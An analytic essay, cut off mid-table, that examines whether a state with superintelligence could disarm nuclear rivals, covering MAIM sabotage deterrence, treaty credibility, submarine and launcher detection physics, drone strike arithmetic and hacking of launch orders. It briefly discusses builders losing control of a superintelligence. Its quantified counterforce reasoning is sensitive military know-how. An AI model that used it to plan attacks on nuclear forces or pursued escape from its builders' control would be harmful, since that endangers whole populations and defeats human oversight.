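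However, the result depends heavily on the numbers in the table. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, barely worse than the 1 it would get if both raced. If the preemption claim is true, that state loses its nuclear deterrent, and Katzke and Futerman say that being at an adversary's mercy is among the worst outcomes for a state. If the 0 becomes −50, the state should hold back only if it is at least 86 per cent confident that its rival will too. An agreement might still be possible, but verification would have to be much better.

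If the value of winning alone were 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rate winning alone so low because a state would have to avoid a war, keep control of its superintelligence, and then survive the concentration of power at home. The few officials or executives who commanded a system able to defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own country. Aschenbrenner worries about company executives having this power and wants an elected government, with its checks and balances, to take command instead, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that those checks would hold.

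They are fairly optimistic about verification. Arms control tends to work when inspectors can easily tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and when inspections don't expose other secrets. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and would have few links to the rest of the economy until it succeeded. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms made it much cheaper. This is a serious concession because Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms. A company's largest commercial data centre could presumably do the forbidden work too.

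### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list possible superweapons, including several that could defeat a nuclear deterrent. They expect threatened states to resort to sabotage, and want to turn this into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would bid for sole control of superintelligence, because it could expect its rivals to cripple the project, at first perhaps by secretly spoiling training runs and in the extreme by destroying data centres. To keep the system stable, the three recommend telling rivals in advance how a confrontation would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting each side see some of what the other is doing.

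TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same case and compares it with the shift from nuclear monopoly to mutual deterrence. That history isn't very encouraging for MAIM, because the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb project, and the American monopoly ended when that project succeeded.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews the debate and breaks the prediction into three claims, each conditional on the ones before it. A researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, he gives a rough probability for each:

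- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China will then take action that sets American AI back by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

These probabilities multiply to about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's guesses, and he treats them as largely independent even though he notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate forcefully. His estimate does show that someone can find the logic of MAIM persuasive and still think it will probably not happen.

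Delaney doubts the first claim partly because he thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and dozens of warheads might survive. The more confident China is in its deterrent, the less reason it has to attack data centres. MAIM therefore relies on rivals taking the preemption claim seriously. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani persuaded those rivals that their deterrents were safe, much of the motive for sabotage would disappear.

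### Red lines and what a rival could see

The most common objection to MAIM is that nobody would know when to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that MAIM as proposed doesn't meet all the general conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI capabilities, by contrast, rise more or less continuously. The usual candidate for a red line is the point at which AI systems begin to speed up AI research, but Delaney calls even that fuzzy. A state could also enlarge its data centres in steps too small to justify a war.

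Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They maintained that powerful states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed an imminent danger to their survival, and that deterrence needs the right stabilising measures. Delaney, drawing on both their reply and the critics, gives two answers on red lines. First, ambiguous red lines can also deter. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. Second, sabotage would start small, so the first cyberattacks would show the leading state where the line was.

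These answers are good if the rival can recover from a mistake. A NATO country that lets one drone through can shoot down the next. But if the preemption claim is right, a state that waits too long may get no second chance, so it has a reason to act early and on weak evidence, which would make it more likely to attack a project that posed no threat.

Acting in time also requires knowing how far the project has got. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American laboratories closely, and thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would give China time to respond. He says this could fail, because a breakthrough in algorithms might produce a sudden jump, and because many influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence at all. Predicting what a new technology will do is also much harder than spying on its development. This difficulty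 is severe for nuclear forces, because a spy could steal a model's test results without learning whether the model could help find a submarine.

Sabotage might also fail, or it might lead to a wider war. The United States could move its computers underground or spread training over many places. Delaney replies that computing power is highly centralised for now, and that hardening it would take long enough for China to catch up. An effective attack might look like the start of a wider war, because the same data centres support the economy and the armed forces. The most severe attacks he lists, and the ones he considers least likely, are nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the country. A state that did this to protect its nuclear deterrent would risk the nuclear war that the deterrent was meant to prevent.

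Several researchers at the RAND Corporation have proposed alternatives to MAIM, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr has since favoured mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

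This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI laboratories. Resilience reduces the reward for attacking, which should make war less likely, but it would also help the leader finish its project. If superintelligence could disarm rivals, any rival unable to stop the project would have to rely on the leader's restraint.

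### The deal Aschenbrenner would offer China

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his essay on China, Aschenbrenner calls a treaty made during the race "fanciful". He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also understand what they could gain by cheating. He questions how well climate treaties have worked and thinks this one would be much harder.

He wants the United States to begin with a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation. He expects them to agree because they will know they can't win, and he would make the offer partly to avoid a last attempt to sabotage the Western project.

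In the essay on a government project, Situational Awareness compares such an offer to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The United States would commit not to use superintelligence offensively against the countries that joined. Those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on technology with military uses.

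The NPT is a poor precedent for China. China joined it in 1992 as a recognised nuclear-weapon state and kept its arsenal. Aschenbrenner's deal would put China in the position of the treaty's non-nuclear members. China would not have superintelligence, and its nuclear weapons might no longer protect it.

### Whether China could believe the guarantee

Delaney finds it hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself in advance, since the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work once it had a decisive advantage. China would also remember that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that challenged its core interests. It could also point to Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from countries including Russia, which later invaded it.

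The guarantee is easier to believe if the United States would still suffer serious losses in a war it won. Delaney distinguishes between an advantage that makes victory nearly certain and one that also lets the winner avoid nearly all losses. With only the first kind of advantage, some Chinese warheads might survive, and a war would waste resources and destroy trade, so the United States would have selfish reasons to keep its word. But in Aschenbrenner's version of the preemption claim, the leading state could win "without taking significant casualties". If he is right, the main external restraint on the United States is gone, and China would have to rely on American goodwill.

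Aschenbrenner says he would not trust the Chinese Communist Party with such power. He hopes American institutions would use it better. Perhaps they would, but China's leaders have no obvious reason to risk their survival on that.

Delaney suggests that the United States could bind itself by having developers require the AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any successor built without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much. China would also need proof that the rule was in the system and that nobody could remove it, which would mean inspecting the most closely guarded software in the United States.

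China might accept the deal without fully believing it. Its alternatives would be to attack a nuclear power or to wait and hope, and a promise that is probably sincere could look better than either. This is the best defence of Aschenbrenner's plan. The defence is much stronger if China's leaders think their deterrent will partly survive, because they could then punish a broken promise. It is weakest if they expect to be completely disarmed, which is when, by his own account, they would be most tempted to attack the American clusters.

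China could more easily trust an earlier agreement, because it could still retaliate or resume its own project if the United States cheated. The two sides might also limit weapons that threaten nuclear deterrents, such as very large numbers of interceptors, which satellites could partly monitor. Neither measure would do much about hacking, because there would be nothing to count. Aschenbrenner could fairly object that an early agreement would require the United States to give up some of its lead before it knew whether China would comply.

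### If neither state controls the result

The argument so far assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the preemption claim is true, losing control would be both worse and more likely, though they don't estimate how likely. A system able to defeat nuclear powers would also be able to defeat the state that built it. To outclass every rival military and AI system, it would probably have to improve very fast, leaving its builders little time to develop and test ways of controlling it.

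This wouldn't necessarily persuade a government to stop. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States cares only about its own survival and considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, it would go ahead. Aschenbrenner also takes the danger seriously, and he again argues for a large lead, because a state two years ahead could pause for six months to make its systems safer, while a state two months ahead could not. But Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that a rival two years behind is the one most likely to attack during the pause.

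## Whether every submarine and mobile launcher could be found

A rival has good reason to fear being disarmed only if the leading state can find the rival's hidden weapons. Satellites already photograph silos, ports and garrisons, so the search is for submarines at sea and mobile launchers that have left their bases. These are very different problems, though Aschenbrenner covers both in one sentence. Radar travels hundreds of kilometres through air, so an attacker can use it to look for launchers from orbit. It hardly penetrates seawater, so the attacker mostly has to listen for submarines.

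### Listening for a submarine

A submarine's machinery and propeller make noise, and sound carries much further under water than light or radio. Passive sonar is a set of underwater microphones that listens for this noise and emits nothing itself. The passive sonar equation predicts whether it will hear a particular submarine. Every term is in decibels, and 10 decibels means a tenfold difference in power:

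signal excess = source level − transmission loss − − detection threshold

SE = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT

The source level is how loud the submarine is, and the transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar. Array gain is how much noise the sonar removes by combining many microphones. The detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the system reports a contact. If the signal excess (SE) is above zero, the sonar will probably detect the submarine.

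Transmission loss depends on the range *r* and on how the sound spreads. In open, deep water, sound spreads roughly as a sphere and the loss is about 20 log₁₀ *r*. Where the surface and seabed confine it, sound spreads more like a cylinder and the loss is about 10 log₁₀ *r*. If engineers make a submarine 10 decibels quieter, a sonar can tolerate 10 decibels less transmission loss. Its range then falls by a factor of 10^(10/20), or about 3, with spherical spreading and 10^(10/10), or 10, with cylindrical spreading. The area that one sonar can watch depends on the square of its range, so it shrinks by a factor of 10 with spherical spreading and 100 with cylindrical spreading.

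By the same arithmetic, software that extracted 10 more decibels from the same microphones would multiply the detection range by 3 to 10, and AI looks most useful for this kind of improvement. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar could improve detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary, and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

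In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) explains why better sonar processing has limits. A sonar can separate a faint signal from noise by using a longer array or listening for longer, but the ocean scrambles sound over distance and time, so each further increase helps less. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, thinks that better processing probably won't make up for quieter submarines. He cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French nuclear submarine in the Atlantic as a sign of how hard such vessels are to detect even at close range.

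Local conditions can affect detection more than decades of work to make submarines quieter. Background noise in the deep central South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 (20 decibels) between winter and summer, enough to change a sonar's range tenfold even with spherical spreading. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming will also alter how sound travels under water.

Chinese naval researchers estimated in 2021 how far away American sonar would detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, south-west of Okinawa. They calculated that an array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km, and a very large array on the seabed would detect it at 5 to 63 km. The seabed array would detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 km, so a missile submarine on patrol has good reason to go slowly.

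Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. In the Yellow Sea, one type has a range of about 3.5 to 5 km. But a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the echo, which gives it time to leave. Separating the transmitter from silent receivers partly solves this, because the submarine can't tell where the receivers are. A state can run such a system most easily in its own waters, so the system helps it protect its missile submarines at least as much as it helps an attacker.

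### Magnetism, wakes and light

A submarine's large steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field even when the submarine is silent and slow. A magnetic sensor can detect this distortion at about 1 km. Some advocates of quantum magnetometers claim 6 km, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so the sensor would have to detect a signal 216 times weaker than at 1 km. Stefanick points out that at that sensitivity, a decoy that roughly imitated the hull's magnetic field would easily fool the sensor. Detecting the submarine's electric field is even less promising, because natural noise hides it beyond some tens of metres.

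A moving submarine also leaves a turbulent wake that can reach the surface. Radar satellites get almost no echo from a submerged object, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), so they would have to recognise the wake's effect on the surface. Chinese and American studies have both found that this can work in favourable conditions. The chance of detection drops sharply when the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong, and a patrolling missile submarine is normally both slow and deep.

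Lidar, which sends laser pulses into the water and measures what comes back, doesn't need the submarine to move. Pimpale writes that some frequencies could detect submarines down to 200 metres, within their usual operating depths. But clouds cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time. Stefanick calculates that a satellite in low orbit, moving at about 7,000 metres per second, would need to fire about 2,000 one-joule pulses a second to place three on a submarine 10 metres across, which takes a 2-kilowatt laser. That is achievable, but it covers only one narrow line beneath the satellite. Scanning a strip 10 km wide would take many such lines and a far more powerful laser. Any other object of similar size would also produce a contact.

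Submarine reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through water, steel and rock almost unhindered. A submarine therefore cannot hide them, but nearly all of them also pass through detectors without a trace. During the Cold War, the JASON group, which advises the US government on science, studied whether antineutrinos could be used to find submarines and reached a rather negative conclusion. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the question in light of better detectors and new submarine fleets.

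### How many sensors an ocean would take

Most of these ranges are short, and Aschenbrenner's answer would be to build enormous numbers of sensors. A sensor that detects everything within a radius *R* covers an area of π*R*². The table divides two patrol areas by this coverage to get the number of sensors needed. Stefanick uses 10 million square kilometres in a calculation about American submarines, which have access to even more ocean. He uses a round 3 million for the waters where China's submarines probably operate, and the same figure for Russia's.

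| Detection radius | Area per sensor (km²) | Sensors for 10 million km² | Sensors for 3 million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 314 | about 32,000 | about 9,500 |
| 3 km | 28 | about 350,000 | about 106,000 |
| 1 km | 3.1 | about 3.2 million | about 955,000 |

These figures assume no overlap. Circles leave gaps between them, and closing the gaps would take about a fifth more sensors.

A state with the robot factories Aschenbrenner describes could plausibly build any of these numbers of sensors. Even the largest number, 3.2 million, might be affordable without the factories, since it would cost $32 billion at an illustrative $10,000 per sensor. Detection radius matters more than money, because halving it quadruples the number of sensors needed.

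A search needs far fewer searchers if they move, because each one keeps sweeping new water. If *N* searchers each sweep a strip of width *w* at speed *v*, the chance that they have found a randomly moving submarine in an area *A* after time *t* is about 1 − e^(−*Nwvt*/*A*). Stefanick considers ten American attack submarines hunting five missile submarines. He generously assumes that the hunters know which 600,000 square kilometres each target is in, always detect it within 10 km, and meet no resistance. At 10 km an hour, two hunters per area would still need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding each target. The chance that they have found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180 days.

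Drones could change this result. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 underwater drones, 2,000 to each area, and each can detect a submarine only within 1 km. They would sweep a hundred times as much water per hour as the ten attack submarines. They would have a 95 per cent chance of finding each target in under two days, and a 99 per cent chance in about three. On simple search geometry, then, mass-produced drones could find China's or Russia's submarines, and this is the best quantitative argument for Aschenbrenner's claim. But the calculation accounts only for the sea's size and omits everything else that makes it a good hiding place.

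### What mass production would not solve

Underwater drones can't run for long. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large one with an improved fuel system could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour, which would take about twelve days, but would last little more than a day at 19 km an hour. Twelve days is enough for the quick search described above, but missile submarines can stay at sea for months and can outrun a slow drone. Diesel engines would extend the drone's range, but they are loud. Stefanick argues that a drone with a small reactor would need the soundproofing of a nuclear submarine and would cost nearly as much as one. Seabed sensors use much less energy, but they can't follow a submarine.

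A drone that finds a submarine must also report it, and an attacker who must strike many submarines at the same moment needs those reports in something close to real time. Seawater absorbs nearly all radio signals, and sound carries little data and may alert the target. Stefanick imagines drones trailing an American submarine in relays, each calling its replacement as its battery runs down. If a call carries 10 km, the attacker needs a drone waiting every 10 km, or about 100,000 across 10 million square kilometres, plus more in transit and under repair. He considers even 10 km too far for a covert signal. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is more optimistic about using swarms to trail submarines. It suggests that drones could surface to report or pass data through underwater stations, but it also treats live transmission from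 deep water as a distant prospect.

The number of false alarms grows with the number of sensors. Suppose that each of 3.2 million sensors checks for a submarine once a minute and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. The network would raise about 4,600 false alarms a day while looking for perhaps ten submarines. Software could discard most of them, because a submarine moving at 9 km an hour would pass from one sensor's range into the next in about 15 minutes and set off a series of alarms. But whales, decoys and submarines other than the ones being sought could also set off a series of alarms, and software would still have to tell them apart.

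Theoretical work on tracking shows that when false alarms are dense enough, a tracking system can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. A superintelligence could design sensors that make fewer mistakes, but it could not recover information that the sensors never collected.

The rival would probably notice the search too. In Stefanick's formula, if the hunter finds the missile submarine at an average rate *a*, and the defender's own sensors find the hunter at a rate *b*, the defender succeeds first with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *b* is three times *a*, that happens three times in four. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead the hunter past sensors on the seabed. China has been installing such sensors around the South China Sea, and Russia in the Arctic.

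If ten thousand drones crossed China's home waters for two days, the defence would have a great many chances to find one. The attacker could easily spare a few drones, but a single captured drone could put the whole Chinese force on alert. It is reasonable to expect superintelligence to produce stealthier drones, which would reduce this risk. Stefanick's objections are weaker against a search that lasts days, because he discusses trailing submarines during long crises and wars.

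An attacker would not need to search for a submarine that had a tracking device on its hull, and Aschenbrenner's tiny drones might be able to attach one. But the device would have to signal through the water, and a signal strong enough for the attacker to receive would probably be strong enough for the defender to detect. The defender could also inspect its submarines' hulls in port.

### The case for transparent oceans

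During the Cold War, the US Navy was at one point able to locate nearly all Soviet missile submarines. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". American attack submarines trailed those at sea. According to Cote (2019), Soviet submarines proved vulnerable, especially from 1960 to the mid-1970s, while American ones did not. In 2015, the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green used such evidence to argue that hidden nuclear forces have been less secure than deterrence theorists assumed.

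Those successes depended on Soviet submarines being much noisier than American ones, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain so large an advantage over Russia or China. China is the more likely exception, because by some American assessments its submarines are still noisier than Russia's. But a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy could not be sure of finding China's submarines once a crisis had begun. Trailing each submarine from port, as the Americans did in the Cold War, would remove the need to search.

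Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues make the strongest published forecast that the sea will stop hiding submarines in *Transparent Oceans?*, a report for the Australian National University's National Security College. They warn in the subtitle that the task of evading detection "may be insuperable". In *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), from the ANU School of Cybernetics, a participant explains that the group looked at detection and counter-detection over the next 30 years. That period ends around 2050, much later than any date on Aschenbrenner's timetable, unless AI speeds up the science.

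*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as a century would have brought at the old rate. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, sensing would be fifty years beyond what its designers could have expected at the end of its service life. The paper mentions one possible way this could happen, which is that AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures and so make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea.

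The thought experiment shows how vulnerable a submarine fleet designed to last for decades would be to such a change. It isn't evidence that the change will happen, and Pruet and colleagues don't claim it is. They write that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

If progress did speed up tenfold, the reassuring forecasts would need adjusting. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for "the next 20 years and beyond", but twenty years of ordinary progress would then take two. He considers AI mainly as a way to process signals, and neither his forecast nor the summary of Sanchez's findings covers AI that invents new sensors. Their forecasts therefore don't directly answer Aschenbrenner, but some of the physics behind them does. Because magnetic fields fall with the cube of distance, a thousandfold gain in usable sensitivity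 would extend a range of 1 km to 10 km. By the table above, 32,000 sensors would then cover 10 million square kilometres. A century of progress might well produce a sensor that good. Whether it would work at sea depends on how much the natural magnetic background varies, which a better sensor can't change.

### Deception with and without AI

Better detection makes good decoys more valuable. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 km, though outsiders can't confirm how well it works. A simpler decoy could play a recording of a real missile submarine on a loop. Shallow water strips the high frequencies from distant sounds, so the details that would expose the recording may never reach the sonar. A hunter would have to approach every decoy to rule it out, which would take time and risk discovery.

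Edward Geist of RAND expects AI to help deception more than detection. He and his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal made this argument in a 2019 article on whether military deception will be "AI's killer app". A system that learns what a submarine sounds like can also generate convincing imitations of one, and it can do the same for radio traffic. Stefanick agrees that this could help defenders but expects it to improve on existing methods rather than revolutionize them, because recordings already work fairly well.

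Decoys become less effective as the attacker's sensors get closer. If a network picks up sound only from tens of kilometres away, a good recording could pass for a submarine. A drone a few hundred metres away could tell a small decoy from a steel hull about 170 metres long. Aschenbrenner's swarms would therefore be much harder to fool than today's sonar, and a rival would need bulkier, more expensive decoys or a way to keep the drones away.

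### Finding mobile launchers

An attacker is more likely to find mobile launchers than submarines. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from microwave echoes that a satellite collects as it moves, and it works at night and through cloud. Pimpale notes that a satellite constellation launched to look for submarine wakes could look for launchers too. A launcher on a road is a large metal object on the surface, so the radar can detect it directly.

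The difficulty is the revisit time, the interval between looks at the same place. If a launcher drives at speed *v* for a time *t* after a satellite last saw it, it could be anywhere in an area of π(*vt*)². At 60 km an hour for 30 minutes, that is about 2,800 square kilometres. Today's satellites can together revisit most of the ocean every few hours. After three hours without a look, the launcher could be anywhere in about 100,000 square kilometres, compared with about 79 square kilometres after five minutes. Roads and terrain reduce these areas, but the time needed to analyse an image and deliver a weapon increases them.

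Looking every five minutes instead of every three hours would take very roughly 36 times as many satellites. That is expensive, but it is the kind of industrial problem that cheap AI-designed hardware could solve. Aircraft and ground sensors could cover some of the gaps. Unlike the submarine network, the whole system could report immediately by radio.

A mobile launcher's crew can best avoid being tracked by hiding it, for example in a tunnel, where radar satellites can't see it. The crew may then leave by another exit or send out a decoy, so an attacker who loses sight of the launcher even briefly may have to start again with two possible targets. Ordinary traffic adds to the problem. If a country had a million lorries that looked roughly like launchers on radar, and the software mistook one in a thousand for a launcher, the attacker would have 1,000 false targets, compared with China's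 132 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The coalition had much the same trouble when it hunted Iraqi Scuds in 1991.

A superintelligence might greatly reduce that error rate by combining several kinds of sensor and remembering where every vehicle had been. The defender can try to jam the radar or feed it false echoes. False echoes require precise knowledge of the satellite's position, and Stefanick says it is hard to predict how well they would work. Pimpale expects satellites and AI to locate "most" dispersed launchers, but says defenders could add tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. Finding 95 per cent would still leave about seven of China's 132 intercontinental launchers and ten of Russia's 198 undetected.

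### Models of a whole attack

Some analysts have combined these factors to calculate what would survive a first strike. The best-known model that is optimistic for the attacker is by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found in 2006 that a surprise American attack would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. The result assumes Russia is at its peacetime level of alert, as Pimpale's scheme does, so it mostly shows what happens when the attacker barely has to search. Pimpale draws on the model and acknowledges that it makes several optimistic assumptions.

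*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) uses a simplified model of nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984, and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". Wu concludes that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. In a 2019 talk, Wu said that China relies partly on the taboo against using nuclear weapons and puts political control of its forces ahead of their survival.

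This partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a state without superintelligence may already have come fairly close to being able to disarm China. But China felt safe enough without the certainty that Western theorists demand, and no one attacked, which counts against him. Wu also thought it highly unlikely, given China's economic and technical capacity, that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. He assumed that both states could keep improving their forces, and his model doesn't address whether China could keep pace with a state that had superintelligence.

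## Whether the weapons could be disabled or intercepted before retaliation

An attacker that found Russia's nuclear forces would have 397 targets: 126 silos, 198 mobile launchers, 13 submarines and 60 bombers. It would have to disable nearly all of them before they fired, then intercept whatever the rest launched.

### About 400 targets at once

If each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others, the attacker's prospects against 400 weapons are as follows.

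| Chance of disabling each weapon | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | about 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping every weapon, the attacker needs a reliability of about 99.99 per cent per weapon. It could reach this by attacking each weapon twice, because two independent attempts that each work 99 per cent of the time will both fail only once in 10,000. This doesn't hold if both attempts can fail for the same reason, such as a locked steel door that stops two drones of the same design.

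The odds change greatly if the rival's weapons share a weakness. If one flaw runs through all 400, an attack might have a 99 per cent chance of disabling every weapon and a 1 per cent chance of disabling none. The average number left would still be four, as in the first row, but the chance of leaving none would rise from 2 per cent to 99 per cent. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, a government that has just been attacked would still have all 400 weapons.

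Suppose the flaw is in command and control. If an attacker can block the order to fire with probability *q*, and otherwise has to disable each of *n* weapons with probability *p*, its chance of escaping retaliation is *q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*. With *q* at 90 per cent, *p* at 99 per cent and 400 weapons, that chance is about 90 per cent, almost all of it from blocking the order. Aschenbrenner's hacking route could therefore matter more than his drones, if it worked. But the attacker would have to keep the order blocked until it had destroyed the surviving weapons.

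A single problem could also defeat the entire attack. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival discovers the operation beforehand, or that all the drones fail from the same cause, the chance of complete success can't exceed 90 per cent, however good each drone is.

### Drones against bombers, silos and submarines

In June 2025, Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy nuclear-capable bombers at Russian bases. An enthusiastic speaker at an event held by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2025), a group that campaigns for missile defence, guessed that the Ukrainians had used 20 to 40 drones per truck at each base. His rough estimate was that each drone cost perhaps $1,000 to $1,200 and carried 1 to 1.5 kg of explosive. At the top of those ranges, a truckload of drones would have cost less than $50,000. He also said that many of the aircraft were fuelled and carrying cruise missiles for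 an attack on Ukraine that day, so the planners needed fresh intelligence as well as drones.

Analysts think Ukraine's attack destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers. Russia still had about 60 nuclear-capable bombers the following January, so the attack removed roughly a tenth of that force. It achieved a remarkable amount for its cost, but a disarming strike would have to destroy nearly all the bombers as well as Russia's other nuclear forces.

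Bombers are also the easiest of the four targets. They stand in the open at known airfields, with thin metal skins and fuel in their wings, and a kilogram of explosive in the right place can wreck one. A hardened silo would survive so small a charge, and a flying drone can't follow a submarine under water. Submarines in port and launchers in their garages are more vulnerable, and an attacker with complete surprise might do to them what Ukraine did to the bombers, but it would still have to deal with the silos and the submarines at sea.

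The mouse-sized drones Aschenbrenner describes would be much smaller than Ukraine's. Each Ukrainian drone carried 1 to 1.5 kilograms of explosive, while a house mouse weighs about 20 grams. A drone that small could not blow a hole in anything substantial, so it would have to get inside the weapon and damage a small, essential part. That would require detailed knowledge of the weapon and a way in.

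The drones would also have to reach the silos. The Russian missile field at Dombarovsky has 34 silos spread over about 2,400 square kilometres, or roughly one every 8 km, and has a radius of 52 km, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. China's field at Hami is denser, with 110 silos less than 3 km apart on average. Small drones are poorly suited to such distances because a drone half as long has room for only an eighth as much battery. Ukraine solved this problem by driving its drones to the bases it attacked. An attacker using mouse-sized drones would need carriers near hundreds of targets, and would also need a power source for the drones if they had to wait for weeks before acting together.

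Superintelligence might solve all of these engineering problems, but keeping so many drones secret would be harder. If each of a million drones has a one-in-a-million chance of discovery, there is a 63 per cent chance that the rival finds at least one. With a billion drones, discovery is practically certain even if each drone is a hundred times less likely to be found. Finding just one could lead the rival to put its whole force on alert.

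Russia did not answer Ukraine's attack with nuclear weapons, although its published policy allows a nuclear response to attacks that disrupt its nuclear forces. The loss of seven bombers left Russia's deterrent almost intact, so Moscow had no reason to fear that it must fire its missiles or lose them. That limits the reassurance an attacker might take from Russia's restraint.

### Getting the order out in time

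An attacker could avoid a slow campaign of sabotage by striking everything within minutes, but it would have to destroy the weapons before the rival launched them on warning. Pimpale suggests that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive before leaders ordered a counterstrike. Silos are the easiest launchers to find, but he points out that they also have the fastest reaction time and the communications that are hardest to disrupt. Even a small failure would be serious. The Russian SS-18, which Stein and colleagues describe as still in service, can carry up to ten warheads, so ten of these missiles launched in time could carry 100.

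Hacking might delay the response, though Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could break into a warning system outright, even with advanced AI. How much hacking could achieve depends partly on whether the network is isolated from all others, since an attacker needs some path into it. It also depends on how many independent routes a launch order can take. If there are five and the attacker can block each with 90 per cent probability, it blocks all five only 59 per cent of the time. As with the weapons, the routes may not be independent, since five radio links that run the same faulty software might all fail together.

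Superintelligence could plausibly be very good at finding such common flaws, and outsiders cannot check how many exist. This makes hacking the hardest of Aschenbrenner's mechanisms to rule out. It is also the hardest for the attacker to rely on, because the victim may have a backup the attacker doesn't know about.

A decapitation strike helps the attacker only if nobody else can order retaliation, and the nuclear powers have prepared for the loss of their leaders. The US government still takes the threat seriously. Its new missile-defence programme, Golden Dome, will first aim to deter a strike on American leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*.

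Launch on warning would probably become a bigger obstacle to a disarming strike as the attacker's preparations became visible. Pimpale expects that states that fear for their deterrents will shorten their decision times and rely more heavily on launch on warning. That would make a disarming strike harder, but it would also make an accidental war more likely.

### What Israel and its allies intercepted

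Whatever survived would have to get through the attacker's missile defences. Aschenbrenner's evidence that these can work is the 99 per cent interception rate he cites for Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a group of physicists and engineers, breaks the attack down using published reports:

| What Iran launched | Number | What happened |
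|---|---|---|
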